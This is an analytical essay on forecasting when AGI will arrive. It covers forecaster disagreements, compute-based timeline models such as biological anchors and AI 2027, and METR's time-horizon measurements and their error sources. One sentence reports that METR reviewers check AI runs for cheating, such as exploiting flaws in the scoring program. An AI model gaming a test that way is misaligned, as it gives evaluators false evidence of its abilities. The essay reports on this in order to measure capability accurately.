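Suppose three forecasters all expect the best score on an office-work benchmark to reach 80% next year. Clara thinks the trend will continue and the benchmark tracks the ability to do real jobs, so she expects AGI in 2031. David trusts the benchmark but thinks progress will stall when companies run short of data and electricity, so he expects AGI in 2045. Elena expects the trend to continue but thinks the benchmark omits the hardest parts of most jobs, such as dealing with unclear instructions, so she expects AGI in 2050.

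If the score reaches 80%, none of them has a reason to move their forecast closer to the others', because all three gave this result the same probability. A better question for Clara and David is whether scores keep rising after companies reach the limits David predicts. For Clara and Elena, the better question is whether systems with high scores can do whole jobs for real employers. Neither question would settle the other pair's disagreement.

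The institute's participants did much the same. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave 10%. Neither group thought the answer would change its view of the risk much. Most of the study's questions resolve by 2030 and will show which group forecast the near term better, although the 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

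### Three disagreements and what to watch

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI dates to three disputes. Their suggested indicators provide something to watch for each.

| Dispute | Possible observable | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will more computing power and data, with modest improvements to current methods, be enough for AGI? | AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own | Software may be unusually easy for AI |
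| How fast can AI improve AI? | AI does more than half of AI research | The remaining work may hold up progress |
| How fast will AI spread through the economy? | Productivity rises or employment falls in occupations that use AI heavily | These effects may appear late and have other causes |

The first dispute combines David's and Elena's doubts about whether larger models will keep improving and whether the improvements will lead to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has the second doubt. He argues that models trained to predict text don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and will need a different design. Success on long software projects would be evidence that such models can plan, but would reveal little about whether they understand the physical world.

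For the second dispute, the share of research that AI does could be misleading. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. A direct estimate of how much faster progress has become is more useful, and METR's estimate for Anthropic has already led some forecasters to change their dates.

The third dispute matters most to people forecasting economic effects. Slow productivity growth would be evidence that those effects will come late, but not evidence against AGI arriving early.

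### Can a question be informative, quick to resolve and hard to game?

Questions that resolve soon tend to be less informative. The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave questions for 2030 an average score of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for those resolving later, though the superforecasters' averages for the two groups hardly differed. This problem should be smaller for AI timelines than for risk by 2100, at least for people who think AGI could arrive within a few years. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 must expect large changes very soon, so their view is easier to test than that of a forecaster with a median of 2047, who can explain away several years without such changes.

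Making a question acceptable to both sides can also make it less relevant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which describes part of an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, explains that tests on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only peripheral matters. The concerned group in the AI study had the opposite problem. Its median estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2% if experts agreed on a solution in principle to the problem of making AI safe. But that group would choose the people who judged whether this had happened, and the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate.

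People can imagine different events even when the rule is clear. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who expects AI to be harmless may picture a system that only technically meets the rule, while a worried person pictures a far more alarming one. One sceptic dismissed the METR question partly because a system might pass "only barely". A demanding threshold reduces this problem but also makes a "yes" less likely.

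Companies can tune their systems for a public test, so a question is hard to game only if its tasks stay secret and an independent judge scores the results. One candidate is whether, by the end of 2028, a single AI system will complete at least half of a secret set of software projects that each take a skilled person three weeks. The answer would be informative for David but much less so for Elena, who doubts that such tasks represent other work.

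A small set of questions can be more informative than any one of them. Two answers that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 would together raise a 30% belief to 79%, provided they are independent given whether AGI is coming. If the second only repeats the first, the belief rises only to 56%. Two coding benchmarks are therefore much less informative than one coding test and one trial in ordinary offices. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four warning signs. Their average estimate of extinction risk would be about eleven times as high if all four occurred and about 70% lower if none did.

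These scores all depend on what forecasters say they would believe later, which may differ from what they actually come to believe. Forecasters should therefore record their conditional forecasts before the answers are known, as the participants in both studies did. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, starting in 2030, whether participants changed their minds as much as they predicted. A similar study of AGI dates could test this sooner by using questions for 2027 and 2028.

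## Models that derive a date from computing power and research inputs

Forecasters can agree on every measurement of current AI and still disagree about when it will reach a milestone, because they have different views of how it will get there. Some researchers express their view as equations. They estimate how much computing power and research the milestone requires, project how fast both will grow, and calculate when the requirement will be met.

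### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential of these models in 2020. It is known as biological anchors because it uses the human brain to estimate how much computation AI needs. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. The model has four parts:

1. **Required training compute.** Suppose a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. It then performs about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. This gave Cotra her lowest anchor. Her highest was the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain.
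2. **Falling cost.** She assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much computation every two and a half years or so.
3. **Algorithmic progress.** She assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years.
4. **Willingness to spend.** She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this sum would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output.

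The spending and cost assumptions give the largest training run anyone could afford in each year. Cotra's probability for that year is roughly the chance, under her distribution over requirements, that a run of that size would be enough. This probability reached 50% around 2050.

If effective compute, which combines spending, hardware and algorithms, grows by a factor of g each year, each tenfold increase in the compute required delays the forecast date by 1/log₁₀ g years. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the delay is one year. If spending has stopped growing, and hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every two and a half years, g is 1.74 and the delay is 4.2 years. Crossing the 17 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors would take 17 years at the faster rate and about 71 at the slower one. Uncertainty about the brain therefore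 shifts the date much less when growth is fast.

Growth has been faster than Cotra assumed. Her assumption about algorithms amounts to improvement by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of three to six. In 2022 she moved her median date to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who put newer data into such models get dates around 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews older forecasts that compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s. The group considers this a surprisingly good record. But these are only a few forecasts, and if AGI arrives around 2030, Moravec's first date will have been 20 years too early and his second ten years too late.

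### Adding AI's effect on AI research

Cotra treated algorithmic progress as an independent trend. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He kept a training requirement like Cotra's, divided software and hardware research into many tasks, and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI takes over the next tasks sooner. The tasks that people still do slow this process, as does the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

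Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI that also includes AI's effects on the wider economy, gives 2034.

The loop is easier to follow in a smaller model with eight parameters, which Thomas Kwa describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two main equations:

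- S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)
- f = σ(v × (log CS − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. When AI does half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, so human labour counts double. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and the higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, CS is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks. The parameter v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

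Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from doing half the tasks to doing 99% of them, AI would need about 1,000 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and about 240 million times as much if it is 4.2. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, this would take three years in the first case and 8.4 years in the second. The range for 1/v alone therefore leaves the date uncertain by more than five years, even if forecasters know exactly how fast effective compute will grow.

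Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and it depends mainly on v and β. The relative importance of labour and computing power matters much less, because both grow quickly in the model. Kwa concludes that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. This seems too strong. He spent about 15 hours on the project and took his parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking around, so his agreement with those models is not independent confirmation. He also thinks the model probably can't be tested against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

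### The accelerating curve in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on a benchmark instead of the brain. For *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, its forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. They then guessed how long the time horizon would have to be to indicate a superhuman coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers and work much faster.

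In one version of this model, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Critics pointed out that these intervals add up to only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10% figure, although that figure had a large effect on the date. The critics also found two different accelerating curves that both fitted METR's 11 data points well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months.

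Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted that the project had made several mistakes, including publishing a graph that did not represent the model's typical results. The project paid the main critic $500 for finding them. But Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo still thought that accelerating growth was plausible. They argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, and that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even without data on them.

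This is a good defence of including acceleration, because assuming a constant doubling time is also a guess about the future. But it does not support any particular rate, and Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. The model's date therefore mostly reflected its authors' judgement.

### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It first forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It then forecasts how quickly AI will acquire research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and how fast AI will improve once it no longer needs human researchers. The group runs many simulations with different parameter values, and acknowledges that data support only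 some of these values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

With median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. New evidence explains little of this change. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of it to the new model's lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone. The old model contained a bug and did not properly account for improvements getting harder to find. Three other changes added about a year each: slower projected growth in computing power and staff, the inclusion of the computing power needed for experiments, and new parameter estimates.

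The new model is still very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR notes that changing the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time and kept his other settings, his date moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster recent trend of one doubling about every four months brought it back to 2030.

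The time horizon required for an Automated Coder is also uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. These are about ten doublings apart, which is 3.4 years if each doubling takes four months. For the period after the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ mostly because of how fast they expect research taste to improve.

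In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess of this speed-up over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. Reaching 20 times would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the threshold to 32 times adds only three and a half months, so this method depends much less on the threshold than the time-horizon method does. It depends more on the starting point, which is hard to measure. If programmers worked only 1.2 times as fast now, reaching 20 times would take 33 months.

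All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods use the same projections of computing power and research, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

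| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 shift came mainly from faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo relied on measurements to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, largely because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

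By November 2026 the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. If one does arrive then, the corrections of December 2025 will have made the forecast less accurate, even though each was reasonable. The old model's errors may have offset something it left out. Fixing known errors in a model like this does not guarantee a better date while other parameters remain guesses.

More data may not narrow the forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive should shrink on average after another year of data, but could grow if progress looked slow. The remaining probability would then spread over later years, when the project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

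### Grading *AI 2027* and backtesting trends

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so the AI Futures Project could compare its own forecast with what happened. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as useful but unreliable AI agents, were on schedule.

The 65% figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. Accuracy also varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the old model that matched the scenario, but only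 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty published graph.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, was more favorable and estimated that events were about a month behind the scenario's mid-2025 predictions. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its own estimate of progress to 70–90% of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national effort in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened.

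These grades show that the forecasters understood the near-term direction of AI well, but the grades provide much less support for the model's dates. Events in 2025 could hardly test the scenario's most distinctive prediction, that progress will speed up enormously once AI takes over AI research in 2027. The forecasters also graded most of the predictions themselves, including estimates of AI's effect on research, which nobody can measure precisely.

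Simple trend extrapolation is easier to test. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 language models by fitting each method to earlier models and checking its predictions for later ones. They chose a method that predicts a model's general ability from its release date, then its benchmark score from that ability. It predicted a top score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. This was almost the same as the AI Digest survey's median forecast and about six points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too conservative.

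An error of six points is small for a forecast made almost a year ahead. But the backtest used ordinary language-model benchmarks, not the long tasks that agents do, and benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. Success over one year on such a benchmark is weak evidence that extrapolation can predict the automation of research.

### What the models contribute

A model with explicit assumptions lets other people find its mistakes, as critics of *AI 2027* did. Anyone who disagrees with a parameter's value can change it and see how far the date moves. This makes the model much better than a survey answer of 2047 given without reasoning.

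Sensitivity analysis can also guide spending on research. In Kwa's model, a better estimate of how quickly capability gains turn into automation would reduce uncertainty much more than a better estimate of labour's share in research. METR suggests repeating studies of how much AI speeds up researchers, counting the tasks automated each year, and giving older AI models the work that people now give to newer ones.

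However, no one has yet shown that the extra detail makes the dates more accurate. In late 2025 AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, and it was growing 4.1-fold annually. If that trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. With median settings, the 33-parameter model gave almost the same date for a superhuman coder. The two milestones differ, and revenue will probably stop growing so fast, but the comparison shows how hard it is to tell whether the added complexity improves the forecast.

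Independent checks are also scarce. Kwa's model is a useful simplification, but it takes its structure and many of its assumptions from the AI Futures Model. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions with no stake in the result challenge the main assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive. This would cost fairly little because the models already exist. It would not replace better data, and one important source of data is becoming harder to extend. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated.

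### Does computing power still predict capability?

Cotra's approach works best when developers improve AI mainly by training larger models. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, however, better software produces most of the progress towards AGI. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no training run had been substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But AI systems improved a great deal during that year. Outsiders also know little about how much computing power companies use, and Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

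Effective compute is harder to use as an independent predictor of capability because it includes software improvements. To show that software has become three times as efficient, researchers must show that a third of the computing power now produces the same capability, which requires a measure of capability. A forecast from effective compute is therefore partly a forecast from past capability. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called the idea that training compute is a single number determining capability "increasingly fraught".

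Computing power can still help forecasters predict when a trend will change. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noted that AI companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. They could not keep up that pace once reinforcement learning took up most of their training budgets, so he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. By April 2026 the fast trend had continued, and he had moved his dates earlier.

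Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better software. In Kwa's equations, C therefore raises capability directly and speeds up the growth of S. A shortage of chips could delay AGI even if training runs stopped getting larger. Forecasters would need to know how companies divide their chips between experiments, training and serving customers to estimate the delay.

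## Measuring how long a task an AI system can complete

Many recent forecasts depend on one measurement, METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project extrapolates it to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, and the LEAP panel has tried to predict it. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant outside the tests. Few people know what a 70% score on a programming benchmark implies, but most have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour.

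### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes two long ones. Speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30. Every task is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can score each attempt as a success or a failure.

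METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. When there are no reliable times, METR usually uses an expert's estimate.

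Next, each AI system attempts every task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

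p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and p(t) is the system's chance of success. METR fits h and β separately for each system, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The system succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

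For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, small changes to the curve can change the 50% time horizon a lot.

A time horizon of 12 hours measures how difficult a task a system can do, not how long it can work unsupervised. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so their speed is closer to that of a new employee or a freelancer. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can do 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

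### The trend and the January 2026 revision

The original study found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2 could do tasks that took a person about two seconds. GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 could do tasks of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Growth seemed to be speeding up at the time, but there were few recent models to confirm it.

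In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and retested 14 models. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228, and it changed 53 others. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14.

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time with the new tasks (95% interval) |
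| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% with the new tasks, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the choice of tasks can change the measured pace of progress, even when the models are the same.

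The revision made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate and is now 2.3 times.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, combined the recent trends to get a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth each year. Like Kokotajlo, its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as the rapid growth in reinforcement learning ended.

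### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

METR can estimate a system's time horizon well only if the system fails at many of the longer tasks. By early 2026, the best models were succeeding at some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an early estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

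In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

These intervals leave out some sources of error. In March 2026 METR examined its modelling choices and corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalized steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

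The analysis also found that Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Under a logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is extremely unlikely, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve much flatter. No task is longer than about 30 hours, so there is little data to keep the flatter curve from overestimating the 50% time horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

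Excluding the public tasks also lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at optimization tasks, and a few of the public tasks are of that kind.

Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

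Errors of this size matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. But METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the others, and progress would be faster than the measured trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

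### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from new tasks, including some that should take people far longer than those in the original set and some that are more open-ended. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

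*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, so the slowdown that some people expected in 2026 had not appeared.

Progress was faster than several careful forecasts. In April 2026 Lee calculated that AI would reach week-long tasks in 2027 if time horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made that January, before she had seen the result for Opus 4.6. Her median time horizon for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours, which is about a working week. The November result was therefore near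 the top of her range. The new tasks make this comparison inexact, but her forecast was probably too low.

Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

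### Extrapolating to a month of work

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so a month is about 167. If the time horizon is now h hours and doubles every d days, it will reach H hours after d × log₂(H/h) days. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. The table shows how this number of days depends on the starting estimate, the doubling time and the target.

| Time horizon at the start | Doubling time | Target | Days to reach it |
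| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | 105 days | 167 hours | 355 |
| 16 hours | Seven months | 167 hours | 720 |
| 8.5 hours | 105 days | 167 hours | 450 |
| 55 hours | 105 days | 167 hours | 170 |
| 16 hours | 105 days | 2,000 hours | 730 |

Counting from May 2026, when METR published the estimate for Mythos Preview, the first row gives late April 2027 and the second gives late April 2028. The November results suggest a date close to the first. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach 167 hours in about July 2027.

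The interval for Mythos Preview alone moves the date by about 280 days. Choosing between the recent and long-run doubling times moves it by about a year, as does choosing between a month and a year as the target. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder needs to handle from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about 165 days if the doubling time is 105 days.

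METR could remove much of the uncertainty about current models by adding more long tasks and measuring how long people take to complete them. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks with four attempts each would cost at least $960,000 in pay. Recruiting people may be harder than raising the money, because many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

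New tasks would not stay useful for long. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every 105 days, making the longest tasks ten times longer would keep the set useful for less than an extra year, and each human attempt would cost ten times as much. A funder would therefore be paying for a continuing programme rather than a single set of tasks.

Better measurement would reveal a slowdown sooner, though it can't determine the future doubling time. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours today. After six months it would be about 134 hours if it doubled every 105 days and about 72 if it doubled every seven months. METR could not reliably distinguish the two with an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so it would have to wait for more models or measure each one more precisely.

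To learn how long a time horizon AI needs to automate research, researchers need to see what systems with known time horizons achieve in real jobs. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help little.

### Do the tasks represent other work?

Most of METR's tasks involve software, which AI companies have worked especially hard to automate. METR has compared time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the time horizon in a field is a hundredth of that in software, and both double every 105 days, the field will reach any given level about 700 days after software does. That delay is long for someone planning for 2028, though short compared with the decades between published AGI dates.

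Growth rates may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in fields without such checks.

Automatic scoring causes a similar problem within software. Real tasks often have unclear goals, depend on other people's work or produce results that colleagues can't agree on. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later found that they did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

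Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' scores on a combined capability index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the converted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's critics replied that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other companies, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. The last point could explain part of the gap, because METR checks its tasks and removes faulty ones, while employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do.

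A constant 33-fold gap would delay every target by about five doublings, or 530 days at the recent pace. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening and METR's trend will give dates that are much too early for real work. Four months is too short to establish that, but companies could publish the same figures regularly at little cost, which would test the trend directly.

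### Human times as a scale

Even if METR measured every human time perfectly, tasks that take people longer would not always be harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from its length and found that the two rise together over most of the range. Between two and 30 minutes, however, difficulty hardly rises. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

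Models crossed this range between about 2023 and early 2025, so part of the faster growth in those years may have come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The best models are now well past 30 minutes, but a similar flat stretch could exist among longer tasks, where METR has much less data.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader objection that we can't say AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer, and that no such scale exists. This is a good reason to distrust claims that AI's general ability is growing at a constant or accelerating rate. But a forecaster who only wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take people a month can measure tasks by how long they take people, without assuming that equal steps are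 equally hard. The extrapolation then relies on the past pattern continuing, which is a weaker assumption but still uncertain.

METR probably makes AI look worse by averaging only the times of people who succeeded at a task, because a task that most people fail can then seem quite short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises time horizons by 28–47%, which would bring dates forward by about 40 to 60 days at the recent pace. But METR's contractors are slower than people who already know a project, which makes AI look better than it would beside experienced staff.

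### Why use 50% reliability?

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it can measure the time horizon more precisely there than at higher rates, although most jobs require greater reliability. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could invalidate the result. If the scoring marked correct answers as failures on 2% of tasks, even a perfect system could not reach 99%.

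For Opus 4.6, requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the time horizon by a factor of about ten, which is almost a year of progress at a doubling time of 105 days. METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the stricter standard should delay when a target is reached without changing the growth rate much. The trends may have diverged recently, though. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% figure was close to the earlier trend, while its 50% figure was well above it. Another reader thought this was a sign that noise had inflated the 50% estimate.

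How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on how easily somebody can check its work. A programmer can run an agent's code and try again if it fails, so a 50% chance of saving 12 hours may be worthwhile. The same chance would be worth much less when errors do serious harm or are hard to notice. Trying again also doesn't always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

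### Dependence on one organization

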